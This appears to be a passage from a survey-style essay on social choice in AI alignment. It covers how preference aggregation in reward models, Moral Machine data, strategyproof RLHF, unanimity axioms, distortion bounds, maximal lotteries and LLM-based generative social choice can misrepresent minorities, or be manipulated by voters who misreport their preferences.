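Some of these differences correlate with living conditions. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who cross illegally, presumably because they see rules broken more often. A car programmed with the preferences of people in richer countries would treat jaywalkers in poorer countries more harshly than people there want.

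A worldwide average also depends on how many people from each country happened to visit. Participants per country ranged from 101 to 448,125 across the 130 countries, so counting each participant equally gives the best-represented country over 4,400 times as much influence as the least-represented. Giving every country the same weight would make Luxembourg as influential as India, and weighting by population would give the largest countries most of the influence. Awad and colleagues consider all three choices defensible and open to criticism. Statistical methods can't determine which of them is fair.

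For language models, outsiders often can't attempt such corrections. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) notes that most datasets used to train reward models come with little information about who made the comparisons. Yet a reward model has to generalise from a small set of these people to everyone who will use the system, as Halpern and colleagues point out.

### Whose models are less accurate

A representative group of voters can still get a biased result if the models predict some voters' preferences less accurately than others'. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in accuracy in reward models for two datasets, Personal-LLM and DSP, whose users are simulated or follow preset types. The table shows how often the models correctly predicted the choices of users with rare and common preferences.

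| Training method | Personal-LLM, rare | Personal-LLM, common | DSP, rare | DSP, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry training | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| GPO, a personalised method | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF, another personalised method | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Giving rare preferences more weight in training | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

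A model that is right only 31.5 percent of the time does worse than a coin toss and votes against the person it represents in more than two thirds of cases. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to training that adds up errors over all the data, which rewards a model more for learning a common preference than a rare one. Telling the model who the user is does not necessarily prevent the problem, as the result for GPO shows.

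Unequal accuracy can change an election even if the errors within each group are random. Take 100 voters, of whom 70 have a common type of outlook and 30 a rare one. On a particular question, 30 of the 70 and 25 of the 30 favour A, so A should win by 55 to 45. If the models are right 88 percent of the time for the common type and 57 percent for the rare one, the expected number of predicted votes for A is

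(30 × 0.88 + 40 × 0.12) + (25 × 0.57 + 5 × 0.43) = 31.2 + 16.4 = 47.6

B wins because much of A's support came from people whose votes the models could barely predict. The same errors would do little harm if both types of voter were equally likely to favour A.

Models that pool people's answers are most exposed to this problem, because they draw dissenters towards the majority.

Evidence from real people is mixed. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models captured the majority's views well but mispredicted annotators with minority views. *P-GenRM* (2026) found no such gap in PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations with language models. Its personalised reward model was 65.2 percent accurate when every group of similar users counted equally, and 65.3 percent accurate on average over all comparisons.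 This suggests that rare preferences are not always harder to predict, but an average over groups can hide a few that the model serves badly, and the model still mispredicts about a third of comparisons overall.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) compared seven reward models with the answers that 60 demographic groups had given in American opinion surveys. The models differed in how closely they matched the public overall, but the groups tended to fall in a similar order from closest match to weakest. The closest match was with people from the South who had less formal education. Prompting the models to favour a particular group's views didn't remove the bias.

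This doesn't show that the models learned Southerners' preferences. Yang turned the models' scores into percentages for each survey answer and compared these with each group's percentages. A model that scores all the answers about equally will resemble whichever group is most evenly divided, even if it has learned nothing about that group.

### Making the models more equal

The simplest remedy for unequal accuracy is to give rare preferences more weight in training. In the table, this more than doubled accuracy for rare preferences on DSP, but lowered it by about two percentage points for users with common preferences. On Personal-LLM, accuracy rose for both groups.

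PAFO largely avoids this drawback. It trains a specialised model for each group, then trains a single model to reproduce the specialised models' predictions. The designers need to know each person's group during training, but not when the finished model is used.

The voters in a virtual democracy are known, so the system could keep the specialised models. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, compared separate models with a single averaged model in a controlled setting without noise. The separate models raised overall accuracy from 46.9 to 67.9 percent and cut the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

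Separate models work less well when a group is small and supplies few comparisons. MaxMin-RLHF, a method for language models, learns a reward model for each group and then trains the language model to serve the group with the lowest reward. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that MaxMin-RLHF performs poorly when that group is a minority, which is when the group most needs protection. Their alternative also learns what the groups have in common, so a small group benefits from other groups' data, but it has the same drawback as other pooling.

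### How averaging outvotes a minority

Even if a system learns voters' preferences perfectly, combining them can leave a minority with too little influence. Feffer and colleagues show this for averaging voters' weights, the method Noothigattu and colleagues proposed for driverless cars.

The model has a majority and a minority, and everyone within a group has the same weights. With two features, each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow. The arrows have the same length, so they can differ only in direction. The groups agree on every case if their arrows point the same way and disagree on every case if the arrows point in opposite directions.

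Suppose 70 percent of voters care only about the number of lives saved and 30 percent care only about whether people crossed lawfully. Their arrows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. The average is

0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3)

This arrow is 23.2 degrees from the majority's and 66.8 degrees from the minority's.

Each case also has a direction, given by the difference between the two options' features. The two groups disagree about a case when its direction falls within a range as wide as the angle between their arrows, here 90 degrees. The average matches the minority's choice in part of that range, and that part is as wide as the angle between the average and the majority's arrow, here 23.2 degrees. If every direction is equally common, the average therefore matches the minority's choice in 23.2/90, or about 26 percent, of the disputed cases, rather than 30 percent.

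The minority does worse when the groups are further apart. At 150 degrees, the minority's arrow is (−0.87, 0.5), which partly opposes the majority's. The opposing parts cancel, and most of what remains is the majority's. The average is (0.44, 0.15), which is 18.8 degrees from the majority's arrow, or about 12.5 percent of the way to the minority's.

| Angle between the groups | Share of all cases in dispute | Disputes that the minority wins | Share of all cases decided against the minority |
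|---|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees | 17% | 29.6% | 12% |
| 90 degrees | 50% | 25.8% | 37% |
| 150 degrees | 83% | 12.5% | 73% |

The minority thus loses most heavily when it has the most at stake.

Real features can make the result even worse. If lawful crossing is scored as 1 or 0, it adds at most 0.3 to an option's value, while each extra life adds 0.7. The 30 percent who care only about lawful crossing would then lose every dispute.

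Averaging still treats a minority better than a majority vote on each case would. With only two options, a united minority of 30 percent would lose every such vote. In real populations, people who are outvoted on one question are often in the majority on another. Feffer and colleagues chose two uniform groups to make the mathematics clear, and they argue that the problem remains when people within a group differ.

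### Who gains by misreporting

People who know that their answers will affect decisions may answer falsely. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that no ordinary voting rule can prevent this. Under any rule that uses no chance and lets at least three options win, either one particular voter always gets their favourite among those options, or in some election a voter can get a better result by submitting a false ranking. A rule that always chooses between the same two options can avoid both problems, but it has to ignore every other option.

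Averaging weights is easy to manipulate. In the example with the groups at right angles, the majority could claim to have weights of (0.90, −0.43), as if it wanted to save lives but preferred jaywalkers to lawful pedestrians. If the minority reports its true weights, the average becomes

0.7 × (0.90, −0.43) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.63, 0)

This points in exactly the direction the majority wants, and the minority now wins no disputes. The minority also cannot do better by changing its own report.

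Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always find a report that has this effect. Whenever the two groups settle on answers that neither would gain by changing, the majority wins every dispute. If groups of 70 and 30 percent are more than about 155 degrees apart, one group can always gain by changing its answers.

They argue that the members of a group don't need to conspire, because each person only has to know the size of the groups and the direction of the average. Visitors to the Moral Machine were playing an online game, so they had little reason to lie. They would have more reason if they knew that a carmaker would use their answers.

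A single person can also do damage. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two voters whose true weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Option a has features (1/2, 1/2) and option b has (3/4, 0).

| | Option a | Option b |
|---|---|---|
| True value to the first voter | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| True value to the second voter | 0.50 | 0 |
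| Total if both are honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Total if the first voter claims weights of (1, −1) | 0.50 | 0.75 |

A system that maximises total value chooses a if both voters are honest. If the first voter pretends to dislike the second feature, the system chooses b instead, so the first voter gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.50. In the worst case, with more voters, one person who exaggerates about a feature nobody really cares about can destroy almost all the value the system could have achieved.

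A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method for learning from k people achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total value, however much data it has. For an electorate of 23, like the one in Pittsburgh, that is about 4 percent. This is because the method must either follow one person, who may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, or choose between two fixed outcomes, which may both be nearly worthless.

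Their own method lets people gain only a little by lying. It learns each person's weights separately, takes the median of each weight, and chooses cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. Exaggeration has little effect on a median, because raising a weight that is already above the median doesn't change it.

The most that anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per person. Halving that gain takes four times as many comparisons. With 23 features and 30 comparisons, √(d/n) is 0.88, so the guarantee offers little protection to a system that learns from a few dozen comparisons per person.

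The guarantee also assumes that a policy can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. This assumption fits ethical dilemmas poorly, because saving more lives may mean sacrificing people who crossed lawfully.

### Changing the rule to protect minorities

Medians discourage lying, but they do nothing for a minority. In the two-group model of Feffer and colleagues, the middle value of every weight belongs to the majority, which therefore wins every dispute even when everybody is honest. For the groups of 70 and 30 percent at right angles, the rules compare as follows:

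| Rule | Disputes that the minority wins if everyone is honest | Can one person gain by lying? |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weights | 26% | Yes |
| Median of each weight | 0% | No |
| Follow one voter chosen at random | 30% | No |

Following a random voter gives the minority exactly its share on average, and nobody has a reason to lie, because a person's answers matter only when the system follows that person. But each decision ignores everyone else. If one voter in a thousand had appalling views, that voter would decide one case in a thousand on average. Feffer and colleagues also cite the objection that such rules leave too much to chance, especially for momentous decisions. A charity that makes deliveries every day could expect the luck to even out, but the victim of a car accident could not, because only one decision affects them.

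The proportional rules that Chandak and colleagues tested on Moral Machine data use a record of past decisions instead of chance. A group that has often lost gets more influence over the next decision, so over time it wins roughly its share. The drawbacks are that someone has to keep the record, some decisions will go against what most people want, and the rule may treat a trivial win as compensation for a serious loss. Voters also have a new reason to lie, because someone who pretends to dislike an option that will win anyway is recorded as having lost and gets more influence next time.

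Designers can also give a minority more votes, as the Pittsburgh project did for its staff. This helps only if the models predict the minority's preferences well. If 30 voters all favour A and their models are right 31.5 percent of the time, the system counts about 9.5 votes for A and 20.5 for B. Doubling these voters' votes would raise B's lead among them from about 11 to 22.

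## What happens when the learned preferences are incomplete?

Even honest answers from a representative group can leave gaps in what a system learns. The model may be too simple to represent the preferences people express, or their answers may contain too little information to show what they want.

### How a unanimous view gets reversed

A model that is too simple can disagree with everyone about which of two options is better. Every standard voting rule avoids this because it satisfies unanimity. A reward model that can give each answer any score also avoids it, because fitting it amounts to a Borda count. But a reward model has to calculate scores from an answer's features to judge answers that nobody has compared. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the score is a weighted sum of features, the fitted model can rank two answers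 in the opposite order from every annotator, even when other weights would have matched the annotators' order.

Suppose a chatbot's answers have two features, detail and clarity. Eight of ten annotators give detail a weight of 1 and clarity a weight of 2. The other two give detail a weight of −3 and clarity a weight of 1. Each annotator makes 41 comparisons and always picks the answer they value more.

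| How answer X differs from answer Y | Comparisons per annotator | Annotators who prefer X | Share predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more unit of detail | 20 | 80% | 74% |
| One more unit of detail and one more of clarity | 20 | 80% | 83% |
| One unit less of detail, one more of clarity | 1 | 100% | 38% |

If the data contained only the 40 common comparisons, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry weights would be 1.39 for detail and 0 for clarity. Clarity would seem worthless because adding it never changed anyone's choice. The eight annotators would have picked the more detailed answer anyway, and the other two rejected it despite the added clarity.

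The remaining comparison shows that everyone would give up a unit of detail for a unit of clarity. Including it moves the weights to 1.04 for detail and 0.55 for clarity, so the model still gives a higher score to the answer that all ten annotators rejected. Moving the weights further would fit this comparison better but the other 40 worse. The eight annotators' weights, 1 for detail and 2 for clarity, would have matched the majority in all three rows.

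The reversal in this example depends on how rare the unanimous comparison is. If each annotator made it twice instead of once, the weights would be 0.85 and 0.88, just enough to put the two answers in the right order.

In Ge and colleagues' proof, every annotator ranks the same six answers and each pair counts equally, so the proof doesn't rely on some comparisons being more common than others. The two answers that all annotators rank in the same order have almost the same features, so that pair has little effect on the weights. The result covers the Bradley–Terry model and a broad family of similar methods. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the published proof contains a wrong parameter value, but correcting it leaves the theorem intact.

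### Whether a richer model helps

Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible model. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show this in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* for scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree, and for scores from neural networks with one hidden layer, a fixed width and a limit on the size of their parameters. Three voters and two features are enough for a failure. Their counterexample for polynomials grows with the degree, from 8 answers for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. They conjecture that unanimity can also fail with deeper networks and with transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

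The proposed explanation for the failure is that disagreement among annotators limits the total size of the model's weights. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large gap between its two scores fits one side well but the other badly, so fitting the model keeps the weights small. This limited weight goes to differences that are common or large, because that reduces the total error most.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear model respects unanimity, even for pairs nobody has compared, if the comparisons cover every direction of difference equally and all differences have the same length. Equal coverage alone is not enough. Developers can easily rescale the differences to the same length, but they may have to reweight the data or collect more to cover every direction equally.

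How much this matters depends on who the voters are. A thousand annotators will rarely be unanimous. But some developers judge answers against a short list of written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, and Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter. A violation of unanimity then means that the model ranks one answer above another that is better by every principle on the list.

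### Repairing the fit

Ge and colleagues first tried fitting the model to majority verdicts instead of individual choices. This satisfies a different axiom. If the head-to-head majorities form a ranking that some weights can produce, the model returns that ranking. But they prove that no linear rule that uses only majority verdicts can guarantee unanimity, because such a rule treats a majority of 51 percent the same as one of 100 percent. When no weights can reproduce all the majority verdicts, the rule has to contradict some of them, possibly including a unanimous one.

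Their solution adapts Copeland's rule. It first excludes every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. Then, among the answers that some permitted set of weights can rank first, it gives first place to the one with the most head-to-head wins. It fills each lower place in the same way. The result satisfies both axioms, and if a majority of voters rank the same answer first, that answer wins.

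The method requires knowing the majority's preference on every pair and which preferences are unanimous. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these from samples, or predicting each voter's full ranking from a few answers, as virtual democracy does. They also assume that every voter's ranking comes from a weighted sum of the same features. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the method may return nothing if that assumption fails.

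Nasipuri and colleagues measure how much correction is needed to impose the axioms on any set of rankings. They add a separate correction to each answer's weighted sum and search for the smallest total correction that makes the scores respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. If the total is zero, the weights can satisfy these requirements without correction. In the worst case, the total grows with the square of the number of answers.

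Each correction applies to one answer, so it cannot be used to score new ones. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore propose a second method that also penalises the weights for each comparison they would get wrong without corrections, and then discards the corrections. They tested both methods on data in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. In each test, they combined 500 groups and described every statement by 768 features.

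| Method | All preferences reversed | Unanimous preferences reversed | Majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry fit | 17.5% | 2.2% | 22.7% |
| Smallest total correction | 1.6% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Correction plus penalty for wrong comparisons | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The Bradley–Terry fit reversed about one in 45 unanimous preferences, so the failure occurs with real rankings, but not often. The new methods did better partly because they were designed to reproduce majority verdicts, whereas the Bradley–Terry model is fitted to match the share of people on each side. The researchers also counted reversals on the same rankings they had used for fitting, so the table doesn't show which method would do best on new statements.

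### Preferences about the pattern of decisions

Some preferences don't fit any model that scores one case at a time. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) gives an example with two recipients and two goods, such as two food pantries and two deliveries. Someone who wants to spread benefits evenly wants each pantry to get one delivery, but doesn't mind which pantry gets which. Asking this person separately who should get each delivery doesn't reveal this preference. The same problem arises for people who want each group to receive a certain share of the benefits.

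A model can capture part of such a preference if its features include past decisions. The Pittsburgh project did this by telling participants how many donations each recipient had received in the past three months.

### How choices hide the strength of preferences

Even a model flexible enough to represent any preference can't recover information missing from people's answers, such as how strongly they feel. For example, if 60 percent of people favour a change that a charity is considering and 40 percent oppose it, those percentages don't measure how strongly either group feels.

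| | Small gains, large losses | Large gains, small losses |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the 60 percent | +0.1 each | +1.0 each |
| Effect on the 40 percent | −1.0 each | −0.1 each |
| Vote for the change | 60% | 60% |
| Average effect on welfare | −0.34 | +0.56 |
| Vote if people answer with noise | 37% | 75% |

If people always choose what is better for them, the vote can't distinguish the harmful change from the beneficial one.

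Noise can help, as in Alipour and Goyal's results, because it affects weak preferences more than strong ones. The last row uses a Bradley–Terry model in which a person with 1.0 at stake picks the better option 99 percent of the time, and a person with 0.1 at stake does so about 61 percent of the time. With this noise, the vote favours the change only when it does good. This works only if people waver because they have little at stake, but they may also waver over choices that matter a great deal.

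### How much welfare a rule can lose

The noisy vote is not a perfect measure of welfare either. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how misleading it can be, using distortion, the same worst-case ratio that Alipour and Goyal use. A rule with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the maximum possible welfare.

In their model, each user values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses with Bradley–Terry noise. A parameter β sets how consistent the choices are. If each user makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

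D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible answers. A reward model that can give each answer any score, and so acts as a Borda count, has a distortion greater than D but no greater than D². For very consistent users, its distortion is at least about β, roughly twice the best possible.

| How often users pick an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | β | Best possible distortion | Upper limit for the Borda count |
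|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.5 | 12.0 |

The guarantees get worse as users become more consistent, because it is then harder to tell from their choices how much they care. The limits for the Borda count are not tight. At 99.3 percent, the formula guarantees a little less than a sixth of the possible welfare, while Alipour and Goyal's later result, described above, guarantees about a fifth.

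An example shows why no rule can do better than D. Suppose 19 percent of users value one answer, a, at 1 and every other answer at 0. The other 81 percent value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With β at 4.6, a user in the small group nearly always picks a over another answer, while a user in the large group does so 39 percent of the time. Overall, a gets half the votes against every other answer, and the other answers tie with each other, so the votes do not distinguish a from the rest. Yet a is worth 0.19 on average and each other answer 0.08. If there are hundreds of answers, a rule that can only pick one at random will almost always miss a and lose more than half the possible welfare.

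If each user makes several comparisons, a rule could in principle detect that the same people keep choosing *a*. But Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still applies to any rule that tends to avoid an answer that loses every head-to-head vote, as most respected voting rules do. After a slight change to the example, *a* would narrowly lose every such vote but still be the best answer for total welfare. Maximising welfare in such cases therefore requires overruling the majority.

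Training a language model adds another difficulty, because developers usually keep the new model close to the original one. Suppose most of the comparison data involve an answer c, and few comparisons are directly between a and b. The fitted scores will mainly reflect how a and b do against c, and may rank a and b in the wrong order. If the original model almost never produces c, the choice in training is mostly between a and b, where the scores are least reliable. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of reward-based training can then grow exponentially with β. The distortion has no limit if the pairs people compare are chosen in certain uneven ways.

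### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A rule called maximal lotteries achieves the best possible distortion. It assigns each answer a probability rather than a score. It sets these probabilities so that an answer drawn from them gets, on average, at least half the votes against an answer drawn from any other lottery.

An answer that beats all the others head to head gets a probability of 1. In a majority cycle, the lottery divides the probability among the answers. Suppose 60 percent prefer a to b, 70 percent prefer b to c, and 60 percent prefer c to a. The maximal lottery gives a a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. Against b, for example, the result is

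1/2 × 60% + 1/4 × 50% + 1/4 × 30% = 50%

where the middle term counts b against itself as a tie. The lottery also gets exactly 50 percent against a and against c. A reward model can't represent the cycle, because its scores always put the answers in a single order.

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to a whole language model. Developers train a preference model to predict what share of people prefer one answer to another. They then train the language model by self-play, rewarding it when people would prefer its answers to those of an opponent, typically an earlier version of itself. They aim for a Nash equilibrium, where no opponent's answers would win more than half the time. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

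The proof that this achieves the best possible distortion is short. With β at 4.6, it has three steps.

1. *A straight-line limit on votes.* If a user values answer x at u(x) and answer y at u(y), the chance that they choose x is at most 0.5 + 1.15 u(x) − 0.49 u(y). Because this limit contains only sums and multiples, it also holds for averages over all users and for lotteries over answers.
2. *The lottery never loses.* The maximal lottery gets at least half the votes against the answer with the highest average value. Therefore 1.15 × (welfare of the lottery) − 0.49 × (welfare of the best answer) can't be negative.
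3. *The ratio.* Rearranging gives a distortion of at most 1.15/0.49, or about 2.3, which is the best possible value.

The proof for the Borda count has to use the straight-line limit twice, because a Borda winner is sure to do well only against an average answer, not the best one. Its upper limit is therefore the square of D. The argument for the lottery also works when the language model must stay close to the original, and the guarantee then compares the model with the best one that stays equally close.

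A rule with a better worst-case guarantee can still give a worse result in a particular case. In the opening example, three voters ranked the alternatives a, b, c and two ranked them b, c, a. If first place is worth 1, second place 0.5 and last place 0, then a is worth 0.6 on average and b is worth 0.7. The maximal lottery always chooses a because a majority prefers it to each of the others, while the Borda count chooses b.

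Maximal lotteries have practical limits too. Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies of an answer can affect the result, although exact copies don't. Drawing lots also suits a chatbot, which answers similar questions many times, better than a hospital allocating a single kidney.

### What a second question reveals

Asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can recover much of the missing information. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) study a large population in which each person's values are a weighted sum of features. They prove that one comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest average welfare, but not to tell how unequally people would benefit. Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights.

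Asking each person for a second comparison can reveal differences between groups that single comparisons miss. Suppose that in one town half the people like both detail and clarity and half dislike both equally. In another town, half like detail and dislike clarity, and half have the opposite tastes. If each person answers only one question, every question splits both towns evenly, whatever mix of detail and clarity it asks about. But if each person answers one question about detail and another about clarity, their two answers always match in the first town and always differ in the second.

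The difference affects what the towns should choose. An option with more detail and more clarity would please half the first town and annoy the other half, while nobody in the second town would care. The average effect is zero in both towns, but someone who wants to avoid inequality would object to the option only in the first.

The finding that one comparison per person reveals average welfare is compatible with the result from Gölz and colleagues because the assumptions differ. In the 2026 paper, researchers can ask about any combination of features, and every person's vector of weights has the same length. If each person answers a randomly chosen question, the average of the chosen directions points the same way as the population's average weights. This result depends heavily on the equal lengths, which rule out one person having more at stake overall than another. The method can still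 discover that a person cares less about detail than about clarity.

Asking people to pick the best of three options also reveals more than asking them to compare two. Suppose that in one group, half the voters rank three options a, b, c and half rank them c, b, a. In another group, half rank them b, a, c and half c, a, b. Every pairwise vote in both groups is a tie. But when people choose the best of three, nobody in the first group picks b and nobody in the second picks a. Halpern and colleagues report that, under suitable conditions, best-of-three questions identify people's preferences almost completely.

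Information about how strongly people feel can also help. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* shows that one comparison per person recovers the whole distribution if people also indicate whether their preference is strong. Halpern and colleagues cite research that uses response time as a clue to how strongly a person feels.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) considers three possible explanations for an even split: people may have lasting disagreements, they may be answering almost at random, or they may want to choose neither option. Anonymous yes-or-no answers can't separate these explanations, but asking the same person twice reveals how much of the disagreement lasts. For example, a quarter of people will choose the first option both times if everyone tosses a coin, compared with half if half the people always choose it. Letting people abstain shows how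 many wanted neither option. The researchers proved that repeating the question and allowing abstentions together separate all three explanations, though they tested their method only on synthetic data.

Most of these methods require researchers to know which answers came from the same person. Datasets for training language models typically don't record this, so developers may have to change how they store answers as well as what they ask. A virtual democracy already links dozens of answers to each voter. It can learn how much a person cares about one feature relative to another, but comparing that person's stakes with someone else's still requires an assumption. Gölz and colleagues assume that people with equal stakes answer equally consistently, and Ge and colleagues give everyone weights of equal length. Comparisons alone can't show whether either assumption is true.

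## Can language models stand in for the voters?

Several of these gaps arise because the models learn from comparisons and a fixed list of features. A language model can instead use a person's written views to predict how they would react to an option described in ordinary words. It can also write options that nobody had proposed. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, which offered only staying in the European Union or leaving it, so an intermediate arrangement could not win, however many people would have accepted it.

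Designers can't tell whether a language model represents people correctly by reading its weights, so they have to test it. Fish and colleagues therefore use an approach they call generative social choice. They first prove what a process guarantees if the model answers two kinds of query perfectly, and then measure how close a real model comes to doing so.

### Two queries and a guarantee

Suppose the task is to represent the opinions of 100 people in five statements. The *discriminative query* is a request to predict how much a particular person would agree with a particular statement, here on a scale from 0 to 6. The *generative query* is a request for the statement that, for a given group and number r, makes the r-th highest rating in the group as high as possible. The statement only has to please one person if r is 1, but it has to be as acceptable as possible to the least satisfied member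 if r is the size of the group.

The process works as follows:

1. Ask for the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the 100 people is as high as possible.
2. Add it to the list, assign it to the 20 people who would rate it highest, and set them aside.
3. Repeat with the remaining 80 people, and so on until each of five statements represents 20 people.

The result satisfies an axiom called balanced justified representation. In this example, no group of 20 people would all rate the same statement at 5 or more while each rating their assigned statement below 5. The same holds for every other level on the scale.

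To see why, suppose 20 such people existed, and consider the round in which the process first assigned a statement to any of them. All 20 were still waiting when that round began, so some statement had a 20th-highest rating of at least 5. The generative query must therefore have returned a statement whose 20th-highest rating was also at least 5. The process then assigned that statement to the 20 people who rated it highest, all of whom gave it 5 or more. These people included at least one member of the supposed group, which contradicts the assumption.

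The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, including those no participant submitted. But it protects only groups that are large enough. Nineteen people with a shared view are not guaranteed a statement, and up to 19 members of a larger group may end up with a statement they like less.

The generative query also has to process the opinions of everyone who hasn't yet been assigned a statement. Fish and colleagues prove that if it can handle only an eighth of the participants at a time, the process may need exponentially many queries. That worst case requires very strange patterns of opinion. If the patterns are limited in complexity, random samples are enough, and their size needn't grow with the population.

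### The trial on abortion

Fish and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o for both queries. In August 2024, they asked 100 American residents to write about abortion policy and rate five example statements. To test the discriminative query, they gave GPT-4o a person's written answers and four ratings, and had it predict the fifth. The predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two true ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7 percent of the time.

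The generative query was harder. GPT-4o wrote good compromises for a given group but was poor at finding people who could agree, so the researchers formed the groups with a clustering algorithm. They then used the discriminative query to pick the best of several statements. A bias in the predicted ratings would therefore also affect which statements reached the list.

A new sample of 100 residents rated the five finished statements, and the researchers used these ratings to assign 20 people to each statement. Of the residents, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented. The result shows that five statements can cover most opinions. It doesn't show that GPT-4o can match people to statements, because the assignments relied on people's real ratings.

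The list also did only slightly better than a much simpler method. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked for five representative statements in a single prompt, 78 people chose one of the top two ratings. The researchers then looked for groups whose members would all have preferred a statement from the other list. The largest such group had five members for the full process's list and nine for the single prompt's, both far below the 20 needed to violate the axiom.

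### What errors do to the guarantee

The proof assumes perfect answers, which GPT-4o doesn't give. A follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), changes the process so that its guarantee weakens gradually as errors grow. Suppose predicted ratings are never wrong by more than β, and the generative query always finds a statement with at least a fraction γ of the supporters that the best statement would have. A group then needs 1/γ times as many members to have a claim, and its members may be up to 2β points worse off than the axiom normally allows.

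The prediction error, β, counts twice because the model can underrate the statement a group wants and overrate the one its members receive. If β is 1 and γ is 0.8, a group needs 25 members instead of 20 and may lose two points. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no process with equally inaccurate predictions can reduce the loss below 2β.

However, β is the largest error for anyone, so it can be much larger than the average error, which was 0.93 in the abortion trial. If the model's error for even one person is three points, the allowance is six points, which is the whole scale, and the formula guarantees nothing. In simulations, errors did much less damage than this worst case.

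The new process also replaces the fixed number of statements with a word limit. If 90% of people share a view, statements of that view get 90% of the words. Boehmer and colleagues tested the process with GPT-4o on three sets of drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. It scored higher than four alternatives on all four datasets, but the scores came from GPT-4o with a different prompt, not from the people who had written the texts. The two prompts' predictions of the same people's ratings agreed only weakly, so at least one prompt must predict those people's views poorly.

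### How well do models vote for particular people?

Other researchers have had language models fill in ballots for real voters and compared those ballots with the voters' own. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, used 8,719 choices that 267 Brazilians had made between pairs of policy proposals during the 2022 presidential election. They trained six models on the choices of half the participants and predicted the other half's choices from facts such as age, education, location and political orientation.

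The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 77 percent of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B were right about 70 percent of the time. In most comparisons, the models did better than assuming that people always choose proposals from the candidate on their side of politics. But these are predictions about types of people, so two participants with the same profile would get the same ballot.

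*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) used the votes of 180 students in Zurich, who had each chosen five of 24 city projects. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 70B each student's district and stated priorities. Majumdar and colleagues, whose study of the Aarau vote appeared earlier in the discussion of voting rules, tested six models, including GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1. The three studies measured agreement differently, so the table's individual and collective results can be compared within a row but not across rows.

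| Vote | Agreement with individuals | Agreement with the collective result |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian policy proposals | Up to 77% of choices between two proposals | About 75% of the variation in proposals' popularity |
| Zurich projects (GPT-4 Turbo) | About two of each person's five projects | About 77% of pairs of projects in the same order |
| Aarau projects (average of models) | 5.7% | About 70% under proportional rules |

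The Brazilian figure of 75 percent combines the real answers of about 13 people with predictions for some of the others. The real answers alone accounted for about 30 percent of the variation. With real answers from a quarter of the participants, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points.

The number of options also matters. Majumdar and colleagues found that the models matched 84.5 percent of individual votes in American presidential elections when choosing between two candidates. An ordinary neural network trained on the same personal information did slightly better at matching both individual votes and the collective result.

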